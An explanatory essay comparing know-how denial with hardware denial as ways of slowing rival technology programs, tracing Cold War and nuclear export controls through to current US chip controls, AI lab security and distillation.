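# Denying Know-How or Denying Hardware: The Historical Record on Slowing Rival Technology Programs, and What It Suggests for AI

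## What a state can withhold from a rival, and how to tell whether it worked

Technology denial is an attempt by one or more states to slow a rival's technical progress by withholding something the rival needs. The United States and its allies used it against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Nuclear suppliers have used it since the 1970s against states that might build a bomb, and the United States now uses it against Chinese developers of artificial intelligence (AI).

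A state can deny a rival hardware or know-how. Hardware denial means withholding materials, components, finished machines or production equipment. Know-how denial means withholding the knowledge needed to design, make or use something, whether that knowledge is in documents, software or people's heads. Officials and scholars have argued since at least the 1970s over which delays a rival longer. The argument has returned with AI, which depends on scarce chips and on methods that researchers often publish.

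### From raw materials to people

Within each group, it matters a good deal what the rival obtains. A program needs a continuing supply of materials and components, such as a special alloy or a particular processor, so a cutoff starts to hurt once the stockpile is gone. A finished machine, such as a computer, works for years after a single sale, though it needs spare parts and repair. Production equipment can be even more valuable, because one smuggled machine tool can make parts for as long as it runs, provided somebody knows how to operate it.

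Documents and software do not wear out, and the recipient can copy them easily, so a single leak can give a rival permanent access. Teaching transfers knowledge more slowly. A supplier that sells a factory may send engineers to work beside the buyer's staff until the line runs, and a state can forbid that help even where it permits the sale. People can also emigrate or take a job abroad, bringing knowledge that was never written down.

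Baking bread takes both codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge can be written down and copied, like the weights, temperatures and times in a recipe. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down, like a baker's feel for when dough has been kneaded enough. A competitor who steals the recipe will bake bad loaves for a while, and one who hires the baker will bake fewer. Neither can bake anything without flour and an oven, which is the simplest argument for denying hardware.

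Some tacit knowledge can be codified. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who describe tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into explicit form and that perhaps nobody can. That definition includes skills that remain unwritten only because no one has bothered to record them. A good manual, or a film of a baker's hands, would codify part of such a skill.

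In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued from the historical record and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial even in nuclear weapons work, which outsiders tend to think depends on secret formulas. If they are right, stolen drawings are less useful than they appear, and a state that locks up its documents while its engineers consult abroad is protecting the wrong thing. Tacit knowledge is also hard to police because engineers can share it in conversation, which customs controls cannot stop.

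### The four control regimes

A state gains little by refusing a sale that another supplier will make, so suppliers have coordinated their refusals through groups called export control regimes. Four of these regimes cover most of the technology in dispute.

The oldest of these regimes was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris from 1949. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder) describes its purpose as an explicit strategy of "technology denial" toward the Soviet bloc. *Regulation of Critical Technologies under the Export Administration Act of 1979* (Overly, 1985) counts the United States and six allies as its founders. The US National Academies' 1987 review, *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, lists the members at that time as Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom kept one list for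 munitions, one for atomic energy, and an "International List" for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Any member could veto exports of the most sophisticated items, while each government decided for itself about the least sophisticated. CoCom had seventeen members when it closed on March 31, 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began in London in 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device. Its seven founders were the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union, which was CoCom's main target. It now has 48 participating governments. The group's own account, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (circulated by the International Atomic Energy Agency, 2026), describes two lists. The "trigger list" dates from 1978 and covers items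 made especially for nuclear use, whose export triggers a requirement for international inspection in the receiving country. A dual-use list followed in 1992. Both lists also cover related technology and software, and neither is legally binding.

In 1987 the G-7 countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal understanding that now has 35 member states. Its list covers equipment, materials, software and technology for rockets and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

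CoCom's successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which started work in 1996 with 33 states and now has 42. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, CoCom's atomic energy list passed to the NSG, and Wassenaar's narrower dual-use list replaced its industrial list. Wassenaar also has a munitions list, and its dual-use list has separate categories for electronics and computers. Wassenaar is much looser than CoCom. Russia is a founding member, China has never joined, the arrangement has no designated target, and each government decides alone whether to approve a sale.

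### What the lists mean by "technology"

All these lists cover "technology" as well as goods, and they use the word in a narrow sense. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which puts the surviving regimes' lists into EU law, defines it as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use goods. This information can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae, algorithms and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training, skills and working knowledge, a division close to that between codified and tacit knowledge. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) has nearly the same definition, and the Arrangement's member states have agreed that national laws should cover transfers by electronic media, fax or telephone as well as on paper.

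The US Export Administration Act of 1979 drew a similar boundary, defining technology as information and know-how, including software, "but not the goods themselves" (quoted in Overly). Congress was following the Bucy report, a 1976 Pentagon task-force study that favored controlling know-how over products. US regulations of the 1980s defined the "export" of technical data broadly. As the National Academies panel explained, an export took place when a foreigner inspected American equipment, when an engineer discussed technical work with a foreigner, or when an American applied experience gained at home to a job abroad. Some other CoCom members also controlled intangible transfers, while others controlled only tangible ones, so the same advice could require a license in one allied country but not in another.

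Under the European Commission regulation, the controls on technology do not apply to information in the public domain or to basic scientific research. For most categories, they also cover only "required" technology, the portion specifically responsible for a listed item's controlled performance. They largely exclude general engineering competence, such as knowing how to run a clean and punctual factory. This leaves a state able to withhold only a fairly narrow range of unpublished, applied knowledge about particular products.

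### Chips, algorithms and model weights

In AI, the hardware is compute, the computing capacity that developers use to build and run their systems. It comes from specialized chips, which factories make with very expensive tools. The know-how is algorithms and engineering practice, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together on one job for weeks. Most items on the older lists have a rough counterpart in AI.

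| Item | Older programs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Special alloys | Silicon wafers, chipmaking chemicals |
| Components | Bearings, integrated circuits | Processors, memory chips |
| Finished machines | Mainframe computers | AI servers |
| Production equipment | Precision machine tools | Machines that print circuits on silicon |
| Documents and software | Drawings, manuals | Papers, training code, chip-design software |
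| Teaching | Training at a new factory | Visits by toolmakers' engineers |
| People | Weapons designers | AI researchers, chip engineers |

Know-how and hardware both contribute to effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the amount of AI capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. A developer with a quarter of its competitor's chips and methods twice as efficient has half its competitor's effective compute. Halving either factor halves effective compute, but denying a rival chips can also slow its gains in efficiency, because developers find many of their better methods by running experiments on chips.

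US policy toward China also restricts both hardware and know-how. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of CoCom with the current American controls, notes that the Biden administration restricted chip designs and design software along with chipmaking equipment. Officials in the second Trump administration then negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop staff of the toolmakers Tokyo Electron and ASML from maintaining their machines at Chinese plants. Design software is codified knowledge, and visiting service engineers bring much tacit knowledge. If "chip controls" turn out to have slowed China, denying know-how will be part of the reason.

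Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, fit the table badly. They resemble a finished product in that they come from a long and costly process, and a thief can run the model without understanding how the developer made it. But they can be copied as easily as a document. The nearest older case is a compiled computer program, which a buyer can run without seeing its source code. A thief still needs chips to run the model at any scale, and does not automatically learn how to build the next one. A rival can also avoid stealing weights and use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

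### Measuring delay

The natural measure of success is time:

**Delay = date the rival succeeds under denial − date it would have succeeded without denial**

To work out how long an embargo delayed a rival, historians have to estimate when the rival would have succeeded without it, a date nobody can observe. Suppose a country under embargo builds its first working machine in 1970. If it would otherwise have built the machine in 1967, the embargo delayed it by three years. If a shortage of trained engineers would have held it up until 1970 anyway, the embargo caused no delay, but the recorded date would be the same. Historians might base their estimate on the rival's own plans, which tend to be optimistic, or on a similar country that faced no embargo, if there is one.

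Delay to a rival's program is easy to confuse with lead time, the months or years by which one program is ahead of another. A lead can grow because the leader sped up, even if an embargo did nothing to slow the rival. Whether denial worked also depends on what counts as success. A rival may build a prototype on schedule and then need another decade to mass-produce it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that CoCom clearly failed to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military peer but plausibly helped preserve a Western lead in advanced military technology.

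Estimating when a rival would have succeeded without an embargo is hard, partly because programs also fail for their own reasons. The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology through smuggling, spying and purchases via third countries, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes its backwardness mainly to an economy that could not absorb or spread what it got. This ability, called absorptive capacity, depends on a country's engineers, suppliers and organization. Where it is low, an embargo can look effective while doing very little. The same embargo might do even less against a country with strong firms, but one could not learn that from the Soviet record alone.

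Secret programs pose a different problem because they are missing from the record. The NSG acknowledges in the IAEA circular that it became clear in the early 1990s that export controls had not prevented a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from pursuing a clandestine weapons program. The circular does not name the state, which was Iraq. Iraq had acquired dual-use items that the NSG did not yet control and used them to build items on the trigger list. An analyst in 1989 could have counted Iraq as a success for export controls. Analysts can also miss real successes, since a government that quietly gives up because it cannot buy parts leaves little trace. Outsiders can seldom check for either error because the NSG and Wassenaar both keep their deliberations confidential.

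A final problem in judging whether controls worked is that the judges are often the officials who ran them. The best-known figure for CoCom's effect comes from Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that in 1978 he estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. His figure measures the whole lead, to which the controls were one contributor, but readers can easily mistake it for the delay the controls caused. Soon afterward, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

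An official who favors export controls can cite a large technological lead as evidence that they work, or a large leak as evidence that the country needs more of them. In 1983 Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who led the Reagan administration's public case for tighter controls, told a House panel that every new Soviet weapons system Washington saw owed something to Western technology. Perle's side had real evidence. Much of it, according to Wallerstein and Snyder, came from a Soviet double agent, code-named Farewell, who gave French intelligence Moscow's list of Western technology to acquire from 1979 to 1981, with the rubles set aside for each item. The list is good evidence of what Soviet planners wanted and how much they would pay, but it doesn't show how long they would have been delayed without those items.

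## The case for controlling know-how first

The fullest statement of the know-how view is still the Bucy report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). A task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, produced it at the request of the Pentagon's research director. In his covering memorandum, Bucy called control of design and manufacturing know-how "absolutely vital" to American technological superiority and said everything else was secondary.

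The task force set up four panels, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as chips. Most of the panelists were executives of large firms, including Boeing, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard and Intel. The jet engine panel placed the critical knowledge in design and development and the solid-state panel placed it in manufacturing, while the airframe and instrument panels stressed the experience of a whole organization. But all four agreed that the critical knowledge was the detail of how to do things. Engineers acquire that detail slowly and rarely give it away by accident, though they can teach it.

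Supporters of controlling know-how first argue that a country that learns to build a machine can make more of them and then a better one, while a country that only buys the machine has just the one. If a buyer later becomes an enemy, a government can cut off spare parts but cannot take back what the buyer's engineers have learned.

### Teaching and selling

The panels rated 17 ways of transferring technology, which the task force put in order of effectiveness.

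| Rank | Mechanism | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Turnkey factories; licenses with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with ongoing contact; training in high technology | High |
| 6–9 | Processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and data; consulting; licenses with know-how | Mostly medium to high |
| 10–12 | Documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits | Mostly low to medium |
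| 13–17 | Licenses without know-how; products without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits | Low |

The ranking follows how hard the supplier works to teach the buyer. A turnkey factory, which the supplier builds and hands over ready to run, comes first. In what the task force called an active relationship, the buyer's engineers ask a question, try the answer and return with new problems, usually for several years. Engineering documents come seventh, below training. Licenses appear three times because some include extensive teaching on how to make the product, while a bare patent license only grants permission to make it.

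Finished products rank near the bottom. The task force found that reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to learn how it was made, rarely reveals current design and manufacturing methods. Bucy's group therefore wanted officials to judge a product by what it would let the buyer do, and to approve most commercial sales quickly so they could focus on the factory deals and training contracts. The group conceded that a rival can learn from a product which technical approaches work, and so avoid some wasted effort. Soviet copies of IBM mainframes are the obvious test of the claim.

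The ranking is opinion. The task force admitted that its ranking was "obviously arbitrary" and gave no measurements of how much time any transfer had saved a recipient. The four panels agreed closely, but they consisted largely of executives from American high-technology firms, who had similar experience and commercial interests.

### Three speeds of advance

Refusing to teach a rival delays it less if it can learn quickly on its own. The task force described three rates of progress. A country on the "teaching path" has adequate industry and engineers and gets active help from abroad. A country on the "nominal gain path" has the same industrial and engineering base, and research funding comparable to America's, but imports no technology. A country on the "slow advance path" has a weak base and gets no help.

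The task force drew these paths as curves without numbers, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the leader's technology scores 20 and improves by 2 points a year, while the rival's scores 8.

| Rival's path | Points gained per year | Rival after 4 years | Leader after 4 years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 5 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Unaided | 2 | 16 | 28 | 12 |
| Slow | 1 | 12 | 28 | 16 |

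Teaching the rival closes the gap in four years. Without teaching, the gap stays at 12 points, but the task force expected a lagging country to benefit from the general spread of ideas too. If that adds 1 point a year, the unaided rival gains 3 points a year while the leader gains 2, and it catches up in twelve years. Refusing to teach the rival therefore delays it by eight years.

Bucy's task force thought that teaching a country to use a technology worked only if the country had clear goals, competent people and suitable suppliers, so a country that was progressing slowly might gain little from being taught. The task force believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe met these conditions. But if the Soviet economy absorbed technology as badly as *Hard Then, Harder Now* contends, withholding know-how delayed the Soviet Union by fewer years than the task force supposed.

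Because ideas spread, the group did not want to guard everything forever. It distinguished evolutionary advances, which are small improvements from daily practice, from revolutionary ones, which depart from current practice and raise a country to a new level of technology. Few people understand a revolutionary advance at first, its owners know it is valuable, and a rival may need new experience before it can use it. The group wanted officials to refuse any transfer of the key elements of revolutionary advances.

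With evolutionary advances, the gap narrows whatever officials do. They should weigh how much the rival would gain at once against how soon it would make the same gain alone. In the invented example, the rival gains 3 points a year unaided, so a method worth 2 points would save it about eight months, and a government might reasonably release it. Accumulated improvements worth 12 points would save the rival four years. The task force warned that releasing so much at once has nearly the same effect as giving away a revolutionary advance.

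### Keystone equipment

Bucy's group wanted to control "keystone" equipment as well as know-how. A keystone is the one special machine that completes a production line and makes the rest of it usable. If every other machine on the line is general-purpose, withholding the keystone can delay the whole line. Computer-controlled machines for processing, inspection and testing were often keystones. A buyer does not learn to design anything from such a machine, but a country that already has the basic technology may have no other way to reach mass production quickly.

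The group also wanted controls on products that came with sophisticated operating or maintenance know-how, and on the few products with direct military importance. It did not trust buyers' promises to use manufacturing equipment only for civilian work. It distinguished the ability to produce from most of the products that producers sell, so training and a special machine tool can both count as the ability to produce.

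### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

The report served the interests of both its chairman, Bucy, and its sponsor, the Pentagon. Fogleman and Viator (1990), in *The Critical Technologies Approach*, point out that Bucy had made much the same case to Congress in 1974, before the task force existed. They conclude that he saw the country's interests and those of Texas Instruments as identical, though they do not question his patriotism. Controlling know-how would let his firm keep selling products abroad while the government kept know-how from future state-owned competitors. The Pentagon had lost money and status after Vietnam and stood to gain authority over exports, according to a review in Phenomenal World of Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of these controls. These interests do not refute the argument, but they are a reason to want evidence from outside the industry.

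Congress wrote the task force's three categories into the Export Administration Act of 1979 almost word for word and told the Pentagon to develop a Militarily Critical Technologies List from them. A 1978 draft named 138 technologies in fewer than three pages, and both Congress and the Pentagon expected the final list to be short. By 1982, Fogleman and Viator report, the classified version ran to over 700 pages, plus 10,000 pages of documentation. It reportedly included cigar-making machines and mattress fillers.

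A dispute over oil drilling shows how broad the idea of a critical technology could become. Dresser Industries, a Dallas company, applied to supply the Soviet Union with a drill-bit factory. The Pentagon found nothing in the deal that was on its draft list and approved it. After public criticism, it asked Bucy to review the deal again and consider its broad strategic effect, and he recommended refusal. President Carter let the deal go ahead. If drill bits are critical because oil strengthens an economy, then almost all industrial know-how is critical too.

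The list never became the working guide Bucy had wanted. *The Current Legal Basis for Controls on the "Export" of Technical Information* (Cinquegrana and Shepherd, 1984) noted that the government had still not merged it into the list officials used for licensing. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Defense Technologies* (2006) that officials rarely used the Pentagon's lists of critical technologies in export decisions. By the time the GAO published *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), the Pentagon had stopped updating the list, and its reviewers preferred to ask their own networks of experts.

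Even if the know-how view is right about what matters, controls based on it may be hard to administer. A customs officer can check a machine against a specification, but recognizing critical know-how takes a specialist, and the knowledge may be out of date before anyone finishes listing what to control.

### The universities' reply

Controls on know-how soon reached universities. Bucy said repeatedly that science should flow freely and that only its industrial application needed guarding. But his task force had also said that the training of communist countries' citizens at advanced American institutes needed better control. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, officials began applying export rules to academic contacts.

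In early 1980 they pressed the organizers of a Santa Barbara conference on bubble memories, a form of data storage, to withdraw invitations to Chinese scientists. The scientists came anyway, and got in after pledging not to divulge what they heard. That fall, as Physics Today reported, the Commerce Department told Cornell to guarantee that an Eastern European visitor would receive no information outside the public domain. Cornell thought this hard to enforce and unfair to the visitor, and withdrew the invitation.

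The largest intervention came in August 1982, when the Pentagon had nearly 150 papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego a few days before it opened. Two were by Hajime Sakai, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Massachusetts whose research was government-funded but unclassified. *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982) quoted him as saying that everything in his papers came from the open literature or his group's own experiment.

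A National Academies panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, was already studying the question. Its 19 members included a former director of the National Security Agency, and six of them received intelligence briefings at the highest level of secrecy. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, much of it relevant to weapons, but found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the loss.

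The panel argued for "security by accomplishment" over security by secrecy. Scientists advance by reading and criticizing each other's work, and American universities were training the next generation of engineers in the same laboratories that officials wanted to restrict. Openness would also help the Soviet Union, but *What price security?*, Corson's own account of the study, called that risk acceptable because American industry and the military could develop new technology fast enough to stay ahead. In the invented example, secrecy that slows the rival by 1 point a year gains the leader nothing if it slows the leader by the same amount.

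The panel accepted much of Bucy's account of how know-how moves. Corson located the danger in a visitor's immersion in a research program over a long period, and not in a casual look at equipment or data. The panel would have allowed restrictions on unclassified university research only where a technology met four conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
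- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Even then, the panel would at most have barred certain foreign nationals from a project and given the funding agency 60 days to suggest changes to a manuscript.

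In April 1985 the Pentagon restricted about 30 more optics papers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark*. It barred some outright and allowed others only if foreign citizens stayed out of the room. That September, President Reagan settled most of the argument in the scientists' favor. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) left the products of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control, agencies were to classify the work, ideally before awarding the grant.

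The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Export regulations adopted a similar rule in 1989, now known as the fundamental research exclusion. Under this rule, the government may control a training method that an AI company keeps to itself, but it mostly leaves published methods alone.

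### Guarding the AI labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for protecting AI know-how in 2024, in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the leading labs' unpublished methods, which he called algorithmic secrets, were a large part of the American lead. He wanted these methods protected years before model weights, the usual focus of discussions of lab security. A thief who took GPT-4's weights would have a model that was soon obsolete, whereas the labs were already working out the methods for the future models whose weights would matter most. He considered protecting the methods more important than export controls on compute, and complained that the labs compared their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than defense projects.

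Better methods get more out of the same chips, so a rival that stole methods three times as efficient as its own would triple its effective compute without smuggling in any hardware. As with the know-how Bucy described, the victim cannot take the methods back, and the thief can build on them. The size of the lead that secrecy protects depends on how quickly the methods leak or others discover them independently.

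Others have since taken up the argument. In August 2025, an article in War on the Rocks called for military-grade security at AI labs. Its author, who has written at length against excessive government secrecy, feared that China might reach human-level AI first, perhaps through espionage or sabotage. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in its *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* that the government has a "critical national security interest" in protecting leading AI companies' trade secrets.

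Helen Toner (2026) made a more cautious case to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, when the committee was concerned with distillation. She described distillation as one of several ways to obtain American know-how, alongside hacking and insiders, and wanted to protect the "full pipeline" of American AI, including algorithmic secrets. But she also said that Chinese AI scientists are innovative, and that a policy assuming they depend entirely on theft would be mistaken.

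RAND researchers have drawn up five levels of security for what they call algorithmic insights. They note that these insights are harder to protect than model weights because they are spread across an organization and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The researchers still think labs can greatly reduce the risk, and that many developers may already take the measures needed at the lower levels.

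The universities' objection also applies to the labs, because restricting who may know what can slow the leader's own research. Lawfare puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading labs at up to 70 percent. A ban on foreign nationals would exclude many of the people who produce the secrets, although Lawfare overstates the case when it argues that the ban would lock most of the labs' engineers out of their own best models, since many foreign-born engineers are American citizens.

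Putting know-how first is compatible with controlling chips too, at least on Bucy's reasoning. The machines that print circuits on silicon fit his group's definition of keystone equipment. An AI chip is a finished product, but the group judged products by what they let the buyer do, and a buyer with enough AI chips can build advanced AI. Krige and Daniels, who trace the American concern with expertise back to the 1940s, point out that the 2022 chip controls also restrict the help that "US persons" may give to advanced Chinese chip plants.

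James Lewis, a critic of export controls, also gives the know-how view some support. In *H200*, written during the debate over selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, he listed decades of American controls that he thought had mainly hurt American firms. He counted designs for military jet engine components among the "few successes", but said the controls there had focused on know-how "as much as end products", which gives know-how only part of the credit.

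Jet engines may also have been unusually easy to protect. Bucy's task force found that companies' own reluctance to share secrets kept know-how from foreign buyers in only one of the four industries it studied, American jet engines. It attributed this to the industry's small number of suppliers, long development cycles and heavy capital costs. In the other three industries, some firms kept selling know-how that their competitors considered proprietary. Frontier AI also has few suppliers and enormous capital costs, but its products change within months, and researchers who move to a competitor take much of the know-how with them.

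## The case for controlling equipment and materials first

Supporters of hardware denial doubt that a government can stop know-how from spreading, though they can accept most of what Bucy's task force said about its value. Methods leak and cost almost nothing to copy, and a rival without a copy may work out the same idea alone. Machines and materials are easier to guard because officials can count them, track them and block their shipment.

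Secret know-how can be rediscovered, as happened in cryptography. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a new method of encryption, which the agency kept secret. Three researchers at MIT independently found essentially the same method in 1977 and named it RSA after themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites the US government's failed attempt to restrict RSA as an example of how hard it is to govern algorithms.

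### From secrets to uranium

The argument took shape in nuclear policy. According to CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, the physicists Niels Bohr and J. Robert Oppenheimer believed that bombs would spread along with knowledge of nuclear science. Much of that knowledge was soon public. Within days of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth report, an account of the bomb project's science. In 1946 a group of advisers under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal looked for something an international authority could control, and chose uranium mines and the plants that turned uranium into bomb material.

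The system that eventually emerged shares a good deal of knowledge. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps states that renounce nuclear weapons with everything from radiotherapy to power reactors, and in return they accept inspection of their nuclear material. Much of the inspectors' work resembles accounting. Governments record who produced the material, where it went and how it was used, from the mine onward, and the agency checks the records. Inspectors and export officials pay particular attention to enrichment, which makes natural uranium usable in a weapon. A state's enrichment capacity largely determines its "breakout time", the minimum time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb.

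Sastry and colleagues give this system some of the credit for the slow spread of nuclear weapons, and note that access to design information has often not been enough to produce a bomb. But a state that has a design and fails to build a bomb may lack either the uranium or engineers with the unwritten skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi described, so its failure is consistent both with the view that materials are the main obstacle and with the view that know-how is.

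### Four conditions for control

Supporters of hardware denial focus on physical inputs that have few suppliers, take a long time to replace, are hard to ship unnoticed and have no easy substitute. Uranium met these conditions unevenly. The most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, meet most of them better.

**Few suppliers.** In the 1940s the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's uranium ore, but the Soviet Union soon found its own. Governments later concentrated on the equipment for processing uranium, though many firms could make centrifuge parts. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. By contrast, only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines for chipmaking. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for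 Artificial Intelligence*, put the American share of the market for all chipmaking equipment at 47 percent, the Japanese share at 30 percent and the Dutch share at 17 percent, so three governments acting together could withhold nearly all of it.

**Equipment can take a long time to replace.** Denial works only until the rival can make what it was denied, and suppliers tend to overestimate how long that will take. President Truman and many of his aides convinced themselves that the Soviet Union would need decades to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. According to Flynn, ASML was making only a few dozen a year in 2020, at $116 million each, and could not keep up with orders. China may need less time than ASML did, since it already knows the machine can work.

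**Visible shipments.** Uranium is radioactive, so instruments at a port can detect it, and inspectors can match its emissions to its composition. Chipmaking machines have no such signature, but an EUV machine is about the size of a bus, and its maker, ASML, knows every buyer. An AI chip is much easier to hide until its owner connects it to thousands of others. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip when Sastry and colleagues wrote, draws more than 25 megawatts, enough for roughly 20,000 American homes. The owner might still hide the cluster underground or inside another industrial site.

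**No easy substitute.** Plutonium can replace enriched uranium in a bomb, but reactors make plutonium from uranium, so inspectors who track uranium can watch both routes. EUV machines meet this condition less well, because older lithography machines can also make fairly advanced chips, though much less efficiently. A Chinese factory used older machines to make the processor for a Huawei phone in 2023.

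### Equipment before chips

In a February 2020 brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Flynn compared controls on software, algorithms, data, chips and chipmaking equipment, and favored controlling the equipment. The brief came out more than two years before the United States imposed broad restrictions on AI chips.

American companies had already put most general-purpose AI software online for free because they wanted people to use it. Flynn compared this software to a machine shop where anyone could make specialized tools. Restricting the software would not stop its spread, but would drive away foreign researchers and lead American firms to spend less on research. Flynn thought existing rules already covered software and data with specific military or surveillance uses.

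That part of the brief is now outdated. Flynn assumed that each trained system could do only one narrow task, which made it reasonable to control systems by use. Developers now build general-purpose models, and anyone who steals a model's weights gets all its uses.

The advice on hardware has lasted better. Flynn warned that if the United States cut off chips while still selling the tools to make them, China would build its own chip industry and American firms would lose income and leverage. The brief's example was the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. After US controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors, the builders used Chinese-designed chips, possibly made with imported equipment, and by June 2016 the machine was the fastest in the world. The controls probably did less to create that capability than Flynn suggested, since Chinese engineers had already used an earlier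 chip from the same family in a 2011 supercomputer.

The US government broadly followed Flynn's sequence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, dates the first controls on chipmaking equipment for China to 2019 and those on AI chips to 2022. But the equipment controls had large gaps. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China remained the largest market for chipmaking equipment and poor checks after a sale let Chinese factories keep using restricted tools.

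### Rating the inputs to AI

By 2024 the argument had widened from chipmaking tools to compute in general. Sastry and colleagues, 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, rated the inputs to AI and the trained model on four properties. An input is detectable if outsiders can find it, excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, and quantifiable if someone can measure how much a developer has. The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain, which gives governments fewer companies to watch.

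| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgments, like Bucy's ranking. The group admitted that its focus on deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of compute, biased it toward finding compute important. But some of the reasons behind the ratings are hard to dispute. For example, two developers can use the same algorithm at the same time, but if they use the same chip, they have to split its capacity.

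Demand for compute was also growing faster than chips improved. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing power a dollar could buy took two years or more to double. If training compute kept growing at that rate, a leading developer that could not get more chips would have a quarter of the compute it needed after one year and a sixteenth after two.

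The group acknowledged that better algorithms weaken chip controls. Each year it takes less compute to reach a given level of capability, so a rival short of chips will still reach today's level, only later. On this view, the controls keep a rival from the frontier only as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, which gives the best models to whoever has the most compute.

### If the secrets leak anyway

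In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, China steals American methods and even finished model weights but stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The group's *Why America Wins* explains the gap "in a word: compute".

The group starts with the leaks that worry Aschenbrenner. Companies learn each other's methods by reading papers, using competitors' models and hiring each other's researchers. Suppose the leader has five times as many chips as its rival, and methods twice as efficient. Its effective compute is ten times the rival's while it keeps the methods secret. If they leak, it still has five times as much, because it still has more chips.

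The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, which is where the factor of five comes from. The gap between the leading projects could be much smaller. The group assumed that China would pool 10 percent of the world's compute in one national project, while the largest American company would have 15 to 20 percent. The American project would then have only one and a half to two times as much compute, so its forecast lead is only months.

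The argument is less convincing on talent. The group doubts that China has an advantage there, because the United States attracts researchers from around the world. It also says an advantage would hardly matter, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a workforce 1,000 times larger, with every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25 times, so having two to four times the talent "barely even registers". But 25 is about 1,000 to the power of 0.47. If the same relation held for small increases, four times the talent would make progress about 1.9 times as fast.

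Aschenbrenner, who wanted labs to stop leaks, predicted in Situational Awareness that algorithmic breakthroughs would soon matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. The AI Futures Project expects security to improve but thinks too much would slow the leader's own work, since many researchers would quit if they had to live on a military base without phones. So much of the dispute is about whether labs can keep secrets without slowing their own research too much.

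AI companies have also argued for controlling compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes algorithmic improvements as "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it has an interest in the policy. Its claim about algorithms is too strong in the short run, since better methods can make up for missing chips. The claim is more plausible over several years, because finding better methods also takes chips. Anthropic also says that Chinese labs have stayed close partly by distilling American models, and it wants the government to stop the distillation as well as tighten chip controls.

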